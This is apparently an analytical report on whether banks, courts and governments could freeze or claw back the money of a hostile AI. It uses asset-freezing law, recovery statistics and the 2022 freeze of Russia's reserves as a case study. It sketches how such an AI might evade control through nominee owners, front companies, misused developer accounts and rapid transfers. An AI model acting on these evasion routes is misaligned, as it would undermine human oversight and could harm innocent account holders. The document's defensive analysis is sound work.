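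A register is of little use if investigators can't consult it. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (MoneyLaundering.com, 2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy for blocking access to its national database, even for law enforcement.

Registers also depend on honest entries. Findley and colleagues found that the British register did not require proof, and that one listed owner was "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". The American register had no checks on what companies submitted either. A hostile AI would probably have given the register a nominee's name, so the exemption may hinder investigators less in this case than the figure of 32 million suggests. A false entry can still help the police by giving them an address to visit or a person to question.

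### When there is no human at the end of the chain

All these rules assume that the beneficial owner is a human. An AI usually has no legal personality, so it can't own a company or hold a bank account in its own name. If Holt were an AI, Reed would be the last human in the chain. Even a register filled in honestly might name only her, and she might believe that she worked for a reclusive investor.

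Institutions have one advantage when an AI relies on a human nominee, because the nominee can become suspicious and go to the police. Strict identity checks would force the AI to involve more people who could report it, though the checks would not reveal it directly.

An AI could also keep its money in accounts belonging to its developer or one of its users. Those accounts are easier to find, but freezing them could seriously harm someone else. If the AI has been misusing its developer's accounts, a complete freeze would also stop the developer from paying its staff, possibly including the people trying to shut the AI down. If it has been misusing a user's account, a freeze could harm someone who is already a victim of the AI.

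Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Establishing "thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Establishing "thick" identity means working out which AI systems belong together as one agent with a stable set of goals. A freeze meant to stop or deter an AI requires thick identity as well as thin.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If the twins share all their goals and don't mind which twin achieves them, the problem is worse, because Anna can confess to everything and hand her assets to Betty before anyone seizes them. The law should treat the twins separately in the first case, but has to treat them as one in the second.

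The same question arises with copies of a model. Suppose that 100 copies manage money for 100 different customers, and one of them sends funds to a hostile project. If the copies share a goal, the other 99 could also send funds, so freezing one account wouldn't be enough. But freezing all 100 would punish 99 customers needlessly if the copies don't share a goal. Banks that already struggle to tell customers' agents apart would find it hard to know whether they do.

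The agents are hard to count because copies can appear for a few minutes and vanish, and models from different companies can work together on one task. An agent can also change as its developer updates the model and its instructions, until little of the original remains. Arbel and colleagues add that researchers mostly have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

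### A registered company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the counting problem by identifying the money instead. AI agents would hold assets through the human-owned, AI-run companies described earlier, which the proposal calls "A-corps". It would work roughly like this:

1. **Registration.** A public registry lists each company and its human owners. A change of ownership takes effect only once the registry has recorded it.
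2. **Keys.** The AI that manages the company holds a secret digital key. It can give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.
3. **Checking.** Before accepting a payment or contract, the other party checks the AI's digital signature against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
4. **Responsibility.** Anything signed with a valid key counts as the company's own act. The company can't escape liability by blaming one of its AIs.

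This would help with thin identity, because investigators could follow a signed payment back to the company and its owners without knowing which copy of which model had sent it.

The argument about thick identity is more speculative. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose the company's money, so it would have good reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own. Companies that chose badly would go out of business. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent, and freezing its money would affect the AIs that depended on it. This account of the incentives is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a real economy of AI-run companies.

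One agent might also run many companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each company to discourage this. That seems reasonable for an ordinary business, but less so for a hostile AI with $10 billion, which could see those costs as a cheap way to protect its money. But it would need more human owners, any of whom might talk.

### Would a hostile AI register?

Arbel and colleagues argue that a hostile AI that stayed out of the system would be "effectively unbanked". An AI that copied itself to a secret server would still need computing power to run, and they argue that a copy nobody runs is no more dangerous than DNA in a test tube. A seller of computing power would have little reason to deal with the AI when a registered company offered an enforceable contract.

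They accept that market pressure wouldn't be enough. Some AIs would present false credentials, some sellers would prefer untraceable customers, and others would choose not to ask. Market pressure also wouldn't address accidents, because someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. So they want the law to eventually require AI agents to register before they take significant actions, and to require businesses to check. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system.

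This answer is fairly strong against an AI that trades openly as an AI, but much weaker against one that pretends to be human, because Arbel and colleagues do not want to impose new checks on people acting for themselves. An AI that passed for a human customer, or acted through Alder with Reed as the director, would face only the checks that exist today. A seller would ask for an AI's credentials only if it suspected that the customer was an AI. The proposal also relies on knowing who owns each company, but the law it gives as an example, the Corporate Transparency Act, no longer requires American companies to report their owners.

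A hostile AI might also register, then empty the company's accounts before it acted openly. Institutions could quickly freeze only what was left.

Registration would probably work best for large purchases of computing power. Relatively few companies can supply that much, and the law could require them to find out what would run on their machines, whether the buyer appeared to be a human, an ordinary company or an AI.

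## How fast can assets be frozen before a trial?

Once investigators have linked an account to a hostile AI, they still need someone with the power to freeze the account. Several institutions can do so before any trial. The table lists the main tools under British and American rules, roughly from fastest to slowest, with approximate times.

| Tool | Who decides | Evidence needed | Warning to the owner | Time to take effect | Duration |
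|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own hold | The bank | Reasonable suspicion of fraud, or whatever the account contract says | None | Seconds | Up to four business days for a UK payment, or as the contract allows |
| UK suspension through the financial intelligence unit | National Crime Agency | The bank's suspicion of money laundering | None | Immediate, because the bank holds the payment while it waits for an answer | Up to seven working days, then 31 days after a refusal, which a court can extend by up to 186 days |
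| US sanctions blocking | The Treasury, under a presidential emergency order | Reason to believe that the target meets the order's criteria | None | Immediate on publication, after days or months of preparation | Indefinite, if the president renews the emergency every year |
| English freezing order | A High Court judge | A good arguable case and a real risk that the assets will disappear | Usually none | Hours to days | Usually a week or two until a hearing with the owner, then often until judgment |
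| UK account freezing order | A magistrates' court | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or is meant for it | None if a warning would defeat the purpose | Days | Up to two years |
| UK criminal restraint | A Crown Court judge | A criminal investigation, and reasonable grounds to suspect that someone profited from crime | Usually none | Days to weeks | Until the criminal case ends |

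### Holds by banks and intelligence units

A bank can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. A bank could use this power against an AI that has broken into someone else's account. The power is poorly suited to cases where the customer is the AI's own front company, so the bank would have to rely on its contract or on the rules against money laundering.

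Banks are fairly good at stopping payments that the account holder never approved. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), British banks prevented £1.68 billion of this kind of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to take. But banks detect it partly by looking for payments that are unusual for the customer. If an AI has run a company for years, it has decided which payments are usual for that company, so a hostile payment may not stand out.

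In Britain, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask for a defence against a money-laundering charge. It applies to the National Crime Agency's financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The bank holds the payment until it gets an answer. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that the average wait has fallen from 3.1 days to 2.8. If the unit refuses, investigators get another month to seek a longer order. Their applications to courts for more time doubled in a year, to 151.

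These reports led to 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints in 2024–25, worth a record £382.6 million, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*. The average was about £187,000. The AI in the opening example had $4 billion in bank deposits, nearly eight times the year's total, so we can't tell from these figures how well the system would cope with a case that large.

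### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) lets a US president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block property connected with it. The Treasury's sanctions office then publishes a list of targets. From that moment, every American bank, broker and token exchange has to block the targets' property and stop dealing with them. The block also covers any company at least half owned by listed targets, even if it isn't listed itself.

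Sanctions reach more institutions at once than any other tool. They can also be quick when governments agree on the target, as when they froze much of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An ordinary sanctions listing takes longer because officials have to gather evidence that could hold up in court.

The act applies only if the threat comes at least substantially from abroad and the property involves some foreign interest. If an American company built the AI, and the AI held its money through American front companies with American directors, the Treasury might have no power to block the money under this act. One foreign nominee or investor would probably satisfy the property requirement, but the government would still need a foreign threat.

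### Court orders

The English freezing order used to be called a Mareva injunction, after *Mareva v International Bulkcarriers* (1975). The owners of a ship, the *Mareva*, had hired it out to a company that stopped paying. The company had money in a London bank and could have sent it abroad before the owners could win their case. The Court of Appeal ordered the company not to do so, and it made the order without first hearing the company's side. Lawyers call this an *ex parte* order.

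In urgent cases, a judge can grant a freezing order by telephone at night. The applicant normally has to disclose the weaknesses in its own case and promise to compensate the owner of the assets if the order turns out to be wrong. The order is addressed to the owner, but a bank that knows about it and lets the money go can be in contempt of court. American federal courts are more restrictive. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Supreme Court held that they can't freeze a defendant's general assets just to protect an ordinary claim for money.

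British police more often use account freezing orders, which have been available since 2018 and don't require anyone to be charged. The Paypers attributes the orders' popularity to their speed, low cost and low threshold of evidence.

Criminal restraint is slower and tends to involve larger sums. British courts restrained £677.0 million in the year to March 2026, up 37% on the year before, according to official statistics in *Proceeds of crime denied*. Eighty-four orders accounted for £484.0 million of this, an average of nearly £6 million each. In the United States, once a grand jury has charged someone, a judge can restrain property that the government expects to be forfeited. Before charges, an order made without notice generally lasts only 14 days. A longer one requires a hearing, at which the government must show a substantial probability that it will win.

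### Tokens with and without an issuer

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens wherever their holder is. The tokens are entries in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), and the issuer can add an address to that program's deny list. Once the network has processed the instruction, usually within minutes, the tokens at that address can't move. The issuer's own terms set how much evidence it needs. It doesn't have to warn the holder, and the freeze lasts until the issuer lifts it. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, will require the issuers it licenses to be technically able to obey lawful freezing orders.

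Issuers still have to freeze the tokens before the holder moves them. If several of an issuer's staff must approve a freeze on the blockchain, anyone watching may see the first approval before the last one arrives. Software can swap stablecoins in a few minutes for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite issuers' freezing powers, which suggests that those powers often fail.

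A court can freeze tokens that have no issuer only if someone other than the owner holds them. Since April 2024, British courts have been able to make crypto wallet freezing orders, which Gherson's *How the SFO and HMRC use Crypto Wallet Freezing Orders* (2026) describes as broadly similar to account freezing orders. If an AI keeps its own private keys (the secret codes that authorise payments), there is no firm to carry out the order. A court also can't jail an AI for refusing to hand over its keys, as it could a human. The police would have to find a computer that holds a copy of the keys and move the tokens before the AI did.

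### What share of the money do freezes catch?

The best figures come from the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers after victims report them. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to take a total of $1.16 billion in 2025. Banks froze $679 million (58%) of that.

Banks froze a somewhat larger share of the money in transfers within the United States, 61% according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting these domestic transfers from the total leaves about $331 million in international transfers, of which banks froze about 52%.

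These are incidents that the team took on, usually because somebody had reported a transfer to an identifiable bank account in time. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre that year, so the team's freezes covered only about 3% of that. More than half of the losses involved cryptocurrency. The 58% therefore applies to cases where a victim complains quickly and knows where the money went. If an AI spends its own company's money, there may be no such victim.

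FinCEN, which runs a similar programme for money sent abroad, is most likely to stop or recover a wire transfer if law enforcement hears about it within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). It doesn't publish success rates for faster and slower reports, so it is unclear how sharply the odds fall with delay. Since 2015 the programme has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover just over $1 billion, so a large part of the money stopped had not yet gone back to victims. FinCEN can only encourage a foreign country's authorities to use their own powers, and can't order that country's banks to do anything.

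Interpol's system for stopping payments, I-GRIP, has sometimes worked very well. In July 2024, a Singapore company sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier in Timor-Leste and found out four days later. According to Interpol's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024), the authorities withheld $39 million, or 92%, within two days of the police report. The criminals had left nearly all the money in one account for four days, a mistake that a competent AI seems unlikely to make.

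Interpol doesn't report how often such requests fail. Its *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) counts 31,014 blocked accounts in an operation across 97 countries and territories, but not how much money escaped interception. One obstacle is that many member countries struggle to work out whom to contact when a request arrives, according to an Interpol official quoted in Finextra's *Interpol's I-GRIP tool requested by increasing number of countries*.

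Seers reported for Reuters that British banks returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million lost in 2025 to push-payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. That is also 61%, but it isn't comparable to the FBI's figure because British banks have to reimburse many of these victims whether or not they recover the money. The criminals could still have kept most of what they took.

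### A transfer at 09:00

Instant payments let much more money escape during these delays. Britain's Faster Payments system moves up to £1 million between accounts almost immediately. In *Following the Fraud*, Westmore and Owen (2025) studied £7.2 million that left known money mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. A money mule is someone who lets criminals move money through their account, knowingly or not. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day.

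Suppose an AI steals £1 million and sends it to a mule account at 09:00 on a Monday, and the money then leaves at that pace.

| Time | Event | Left in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The money arrives | £1,000,000 |
| Monday 09:15 | Nobody has noticed | about £720,000 |
| Monday 10:00 | Nobody has noticed | about £470,000 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The victim reports the theft | under £150,000 |
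| Wednesday 09:00 | A court order reaches the bank | about £45,000 |

The Wednesday figure assumes that money keeps leaving at the same average rate as between the first hour and the end of the first day. At that rate, a bank that froze the account as soon as it got the report would save about three times as much as one that waited for the order. But by the time the report arrived, over 85% of the money would already be gone.

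The FBI's results are much better than this. Its cases often involve large wire transfers, which can be slower, and its team selects cases it has some chance of winning. The mule data cover a fairly small sum at a single bank, so other banks may see a different pattern.

It may also still be possible to freeze money that has left the first account. Most of the payments out of the mule accounts were Faster Payments, so they went to other British accounts. Nearly a fifth were debit card purchases, and about a tenth of the money went out as cash. One firm received 20% of the onward Faster Payments by value, so calling a few firms quickly could stop a good deal of the money. The FBI's team already asks for freezes at the "second hop" when it knows where the money went. This is harder when an account takeover involves many simultaneous payments, and some involve 50 or more to different accounts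 at several banks.

Moving money between accounts mostly reduces *f*, the share of unspent wealth that institutions manage to freeze. It doesn't count as conversion in the earlier model, because the AI still depends on a bank to honour its claim. The worked example assumed that *f* was 90%. If it were 58%, the FBI's rate, an AI with an average conversion time of 24 months would keep 62% of its wealth instead of 44%, and one with an average of 3 months would keep 83% instead of 78%. The FBI's rate is an imperfect substitute, because it already reflects money that criminals moved before anyone reported them.

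Even when the law allows a freeze without notice, the first freeze warns the AI because its payments stop working. It could then empty its other accounts in seconds. Institutions that know of several accounts would therefore usually do better to prepare all the orders first and serve them together. A week of preparation would let the 3-month spender convert about 7% of its remaining money, but that would probably do less harm than giving the AI a chance to move everything else.

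### Could an order name an AI?

An AI usually isn't a legal person, so a court can't treat it as a defendant and the US Treasury can't list it as a sanctioned person. This matters less than it might seem, because banks need a customer or account number to search for anyway.

An account freezing order targets an account, so investigators don't need to know who controls it. American sanctions lists also include ships and crypto wallet addresses. If an account belongs to a front company, authorities could use any of these tools to name the company. An order against the AI's developer or operator could cover accounts that the AI has been misusing.

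English courts can also act against unidentified people. In *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2017), hackers had broken into a company's email and sent its bank false payment instructions. The judge granted a worldwide freezing order against the unknown wrongdoers, and the company could serve it on the banks that had received the money. An applicant could likewise seek an order against whoever controlled an AI's accounts, without naming them. If it later turned out that no human controlled the accounts, the order might lack a valid defendant, but the banks would already have stopped the payments.

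The harder legal question is whether anybody has committed a crime. The British powers over criminal property depend on criminal conduct, and an AI can't be guilty of an offence. If the AI stole the money, the theft would probably be enough to justify suspicion at this early stage. If it earned the money lawfully and planned to use it against people, a lawyer for the front company could argue that no person had done or intended anything unlawful. No court seems to have decided this. Investigators might look for a smaller offence, such as a nominee's lie to the bank about who controlled the company.

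In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' tokens to hide where they came from. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the emergency powers didn't cover the parts of the service that nobody could alter or control, because those parts weren't property. Most AI models belong to a company and run on somebody's computers, so the ruling wouldn't protect them. But it might protect an unalterable program that an AI had put on a blockchain to hold and pay out its money.

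### How owners can fight back

An AI can't appear in court on its own behalf, but its front company can hire lawyers, and the AI can help them write the arguments. Their options depend on the tool:

- **Sanctions.** The owner can ask the Treasury to remove it from the list, or sue. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and the property stays blocked in the meantime. The Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, in February 2006 while it investigated, and a federal court didn't rule until 2009 that this had violated the charity's constitutional rights.
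- **English freezing orders.** The owner can argue at the next hearing that the case is weak, that the assets were never at risk, or that the applicant hid something from the judge.
- **Account freezing orders.** Anyone affected can ask the court to change or cancel the order.
- **American criminal restraint.** After *Kaley v United States* (2014), defendants can't use a hearing on the freeze to reopen the grand jury's decision that there was probable cause to charge them. *Luis v United States* (2016) lets them use money unconnected with the crime to pay for a lawyer.

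These protections matter because institutions will sometimes freeze the wrong account, which may belong to a business that an AI has deceived. A hostile AI can use the protections too, because the standard English freezing order lets a company keep making payments in the ordinary and proper course of business. If the company were a front for the AI and the court didn't yet know that, those payments could include the electricity bill for its chips.

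## What did the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves achieve?

Most of the freezes described so far involved much less money than a hostile AI might hold. In 2022, however, a group of governments stopped Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves. This is probably the largest test yet of the claim that institutions can make wealth useless to its owner.

### From invasion to freeze

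Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. Two days later, the leaders of the European Commission and six Western countries promised to stop the Russian central bank from using its reserves to undermine their sanctions (European Commission, *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022). On Monday 28 February, the United States banned Americans from dealing with the bank (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia*). Canada and the EU imposed similar bans. The restrictions therefore took legal effect four days after the invasion and two days after the leaders' promise.

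Russia had $643.2 billion in reserves on 18 February 2022, according to Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022). Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) puts the frozen part at about €260 billion ($300 billion), which is roughly 47% of the total. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for other financial institutions.

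### How the freeze works

A central bank keeps foreign reserves partly to support its own currency in a crisis. Apart from gold, these reserves are mostly bonds and deposits abroad. The Bank of Russia (2022) reported that in June 2021, foreign government bonds made up 38% of its foreign currency and gold, and deposits and accounts with foreign institutions made up another 24%. The bank can use these assets only by sending instructions to whoever keeps the records.

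Suppose the Bank of Russia wants to support the ruble by selling a €100 million German bond that it holds at Euroclear. Euroclear has to deliver the bond to a buyer, a bank has to credit the Bank of Russia with the euros, and someone has to sell it rubles for those euros. The sanctions made it illegal for Euroclear and Western banks to do their part, so the sale could be blocked without seizing anything. The Government of Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022) states that the aim was to stop Russia from deploying or converting its reserves.

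When the bond matures, the German government still repays it, but Euroclear can't pass the money on. The frozen bonds have therefore gradually turned into cash. By June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which now governs the freeze, comes very close to the first premise of the money-as-claim argument. It describes the central bank's assets as "a claim against Union financial institutions" and says that the restrictions don't affect who owns them. Russia still has its claim, but the institutions that owe it the money are barred from paying.

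### How Russia had prepared

Russia had expected something like the freeze since 2014, when it annexed Crimea and Western countries imposed their first sanctions over Ukraine. The Bank of Russia (2022) reported that it cut the US dollar's share of its reserves from 41.6% at the end of 2013 to 10.9% at the end of 2021. Over the same period, gold's share rose from 8.3% to 21.5% and the Chinese yuan's from zero to 17.1%. The bank kept all its gold in vaults inside Russia.

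The table shows what the bank held just before the war. The euro's share comes from Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*.

| Holding | Share at the end of 2021 | What Russia needed in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Euros | 33.9% | Mostly banks and depositories in the EU |
| Gold | 21.5% | A buyer |
| Yuan | 17.1% | Chinese institutions |
| US dollars | 10.9% | Mostly American banks |
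| Other currencies, mainly pounds, yen and Canadian dollars | 16.6% | Mostly banks in other countries that joined the freeze |

Gold and yuan made up 38.6% of Russia's reserves. The other 61% was worth about $390 billion, so the governments froze roughly three quarters of what looked exposed to sanctions. Some of the remaining quarter may have been held at international institutions or in countries that did not join the sanctions, but the published figures don't account for all of it.

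The Bank of Russia kept so much of its reserves where other governments could freeze them because it was preparing for two kinds of crisis. In April 2022 its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, described the reserves as "two safety cushions" (Bank of Russia, 2022). One was for a geopolitical crisis that might cut Russia off from most reserve currencies, and the other was for a financial crisis, like those of 2008 and 2014, in which Russian companies and banks would need dollars and euros to pay their debts. Gold stored in Moscow is safe from sanctions, but companies can't easily use it to repay loans in euros.

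Returns don't explain why Russia's central bank held euros. In the year to June 2021, it lost 0.54% on its euro portfolio and earned 2.24% on its yuan, each measured in its own currency. Moving from dollars to euros protected Russia only if the United States acted without Europe. The dollar's share of the reserves fell by about 10 percentage points during 2021, but nearly half of that went into euros, and most of the money frozen in 2022 was in euros.

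The bank's rules on credit risk were not much help either. They required foreign debtors to have a credit rating of at least A, but a rating mainly measures a debtor's ability to pay and reflects little of the risk that its government will block payment.

### What happened to the Russian economy

In its review of the crisis, the Bank of Russia said that the freeze had limited its ability to steady the ruble by selling foreign currency. It had to use other tools:

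- It raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%.
- It made exporters sell 80% of their foreign currency earnings.
- It restricted transfers abroad and stopped investors from "unfriendly" countries selling Russian securities.
- It suspended share trading in Moscow.
- It lent banks ten trillion rubles as customers rushed to withdraw cash.

These measures were costly, but they worked quickly. Households began putting money back into banks in mid-March. The ruble lost about a third of its value against the dollar in the first two weeks of the war but was back to its pre-invasion level in April.

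Russia also continued to earn foreign currency, and a licence the U.S. Treasury issued alongside its ban allowed certain energy-related transactions with the central bank. Energy prices were high and imports fell, so Russia's current-account surplus, broadly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there, was over $220 billion in 2022. That was nearly three quarters of the roughly $300 billion in reserves that the freeze stopped it from using. Much of the new money went to private companies, so it wasn't the same kind of asset, but Russia had much less need of its old reserves.

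Economists have struggled to say how much damage the freeze did, partly because it came with many other sanctions. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by about 1–2%. This suggests that early forecasts overestimated the combined effect of the sanctions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the freeze.

They also disagreed about the ruble. Some took its recovery as proof that the sanctions had failed. The economists Oleg Itskhoki and Dmitry Mukhin argued that the exchange rate was a poor measure of the sanctions' effect. Freezing a country's reserves weakens its currency, but restricting its imports strengthens it, because people need less foreign money when there is less they can buy with it. A country can therefore get poorer while its currency rises. Their argument seems right, so the ruble's recovery doesn't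 show whether the sanctions worked.

The Bank of Russia thought that diversifying its reserves for years had significantly reduced the damage, though it had an interest in defending its record. In 2025, the Council of the EU agreed that Russian growth had been robust since 2022, but attributed it largely to military spending and noted that it had slowed markedly that year as oil prices dropped. The Council expected Russia to spend any released money directly on the war, which suggests that the freeze may matter more as Russia's other income declines.

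The war has continued since the freeze. Russia already had an army, weapons factories and oil fields, and it could pay its soldiers in rubles, which its own central bank issues. None of these depended on the reserves held at Euroclear. A misaligned AI could be in a similar position if it already owned chips and a profitable business when institutions froze its savings. Unless the institutions also cut off its income, it could pay its running costs from new sales.

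### Frozen but not confiscated

The governments have taken some of the income from the assets but not the assets themselves. Euroclear invests the cash it can't pay out. It earned about €17 billion in interest this way between 2022 and 2025, according to annual figures from Interfax (2026), and another €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The EU has received about €8 billion since 2024, according to Mamaev's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (2026). The EU uses the money to support Ukraine, reasoning that the cash on Euroclear's balance sheet doesn't belong to the Russian central bank.

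Confiscating the rest would be much harder. International law generally protects central banks' property from seizure by foreign states. Euroclear would also be exposed, because it has about €9 billion of core capital against €202 billion of sanctioned assets. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) that no amount of capital would let the company survive a unilateral confiscation or forced transfer. Its shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first. Urbain also said international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law.

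This is the concern Guive raised about expropriation damaging trust in everyone's property. It applies less to an AI's front company, which has no state immunity and would rarely make up most of a depository's balance sheet. Urbain also has reason to emphasise the danger, since Euroclear would bear much of the cost. The 2022 freeze has not driven Euroclear's customers away. In June 2026 the company held more than €45 trillion for them, and its underlying business income was up 8% on the year before.

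### The indefinite freeze and the dispute over a loan

Until December 2025, all 27 EU governments had to agree every six months to keep the assets frozen. Any one of them could have released the money by refusing. If the chance of a refusal had been 5% each time, an invented figure, the freeze would have had about a 60% chance of lasting five years.

An AI might have to capture many institutions to avoid a freeze. If the freeze needs unanimous renewal, however, the AI would have to win over only one government to undo it.

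On 12 December 2025, the EU removed this weakness by using Article 122 of its main treaty, which covers economic emergencies and allows a decision by qualified majority. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that the assets now stay frozen until a qualified majority votes to release them. Before that can happen, Russia must end the war and pay Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and its actions must no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission's first annual review is due by 31 December 2026.

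Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the move unlawful. Belgium reportedly voted for it, but joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), legal scholars similarly argued that the freeze was really a foreign policy measure and that the EU had used the wrong legal power.

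The Commission also wanted to use the frozen assets to finance a loan to Ukraine, which Ukraine would repay from Russian reparations. Germany pushed for this plan, but Belgium opposed it, and EU leaders chose to borrow €90 billion jointly on financial markets instead, as Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls* reported. The Verfassungsblog post nevertheless treats the assets as security for the new loan, and warns that a faulty legal basis could make that security hard to enforce.

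Governments agreed within days to stop Russia from using the money, but after nearly four years they still couldn't agree to spend it themselves. The freeze matters most for the argument that money is only a claim. An AI that can't use its money gains nothing if nobody else can use it either, unless the freeze later ends.

### Russia's lawsuits

Russia's central bank has gone to court in several places to get its frozen reserves back. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled in its favour against Euroclear, and another court rejected Euroclear's appeal in July. Euroclear doesn't accept the Russian courts' jurisdiction, and EU law doesn't recognise the claims, so the judgment is of little use inside the EU.

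The bank is also suing in the EU's courts. In September it challenged a regulation that stops it recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). In October, RAPSI's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reported that 12 member states and the Commission could join the bank's case against the Council. The bank has also asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear for documents that might show Euroclear helped shape EU legislation (The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026)).

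In a related case in September, the EU's court dismissed Hungary's challenge to aid for Ukraine funded from the assets, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026). In November, Nabiullina said that Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad, partly through substitute bonds. That did not mean the central bank had recovered its reserves, and Euroclear still held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September.

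### What four days can and can't tell us about an AI

The 2022 freeze is good evidence that institutions can act quickly after recognition, even against a powerful owner. In four days, an AI with an average conversion time of 3 months would convert only about 4% of its remaining money. If institutions always moved this fast, the opening example's one-month delay between recognition and effective action would be much too pessimistic.

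But the case provides very little evidence of how long recognition takes. Russia invaded Ukraine with a large army and announced the operation the same day, so nobody had to rule out a software error or look for a hidden culprit. The accounts also belonged openly to the central bank, which had been publishing how its reserves were divided by currency and country. It suspended those reports only in March 2022, to reduce the risk from sanctions. A hostile AI would presumably hide its accounts and holdings from the start.

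The timing also worked against Russia. The governments announced their plan on a Saturday, when the main financial markets were closed, and the American ban took effect that Monday. An AI holding bitcoin could have moved it over the weekend.

The eight years before the invasion may be a better guide to what an owner can do with advance warning. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2021, the exposed share of Russia's reserves, meaning everything outside gold and yuan, fell from about 92% to 61%. If Russia had moved money at a constant rate and prices hadn't changed, the average dollar would have taken about 20 years to move into gold or yuan. Even that pace overstates Russia's conversion in the strict sense, since yuan deposits still depend on Chinese banks.

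An AI with an average conversion time of 24 months would have had about 2% of its money left to freeze after eight years. Russia moved much more slowly because it needed dollars and euros for a possible financial crisis. An AI that wanted chips and laboratories would have no currency to defend, and so less reason to leave its money where Western institutions could block it.

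## Can money already spent be recovered?

Russia's central bank lost the use of money that it still held. If a misaligned AI had spent most of its fortune before recognition, institutions would have much less to freeze and would have to go after its purchases or the people it had paid. One objection to the money-as-claim argument is that these efforts would fail, so money spent early would keep its full value. The worked example comes close to this position because it assumes that institutions recover only 10% of converted wealth (*c* = 0.1). The law and past recoveries suggest that this figure is too low for some purchases and too high for others.

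Suppose the AI's front company pays $100 million for chips. The authorities could try to recover the money from the seller, but taking it from an honest seller would leave the AI with its chips. Taking the chips from the company would weaken the AI, even if the seller kept all the money.

### Getting money back from the people who received it

In the United States, clawback mostly happens through bankruptcy. A trustee can take over whatever a bankrupt company still owns, including any chips, and sell it to pay creditors. The trustee can also cancel some of the company's earlier payments. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* allows this for payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the trustee shows that the company either intended the payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or got less than reasonably equivalent value while it was insolvent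 or close to it.

Someone who took the payment in good faith can keep it, up to the value of what they gave in return. The appeals judge Gregg Costa describes this as a defence for the innocent recipient of a fraudulent transfer. If the chips in the example were worth only $60 million, an honest seller could keep $60 million and might have to return the other $40 million. A seller who knew what the buyer was planning might have to return all of it. The American Bankruptcy Institute sets out a rule under which the trustee could also pursue later recipients if the seller had passed the money on. They too have a defence if they gave value in good faith.

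The two-year limit rises to ten years if the debtor tried to cheat creditors by moving property into a trust for its own benefit. State laws can also reach back further than the federal rule, according to *Enhancing the Estate*, a text on bankruptcy law. The trustee in the Madoff case reached several settlements based on six years of withdrawals.

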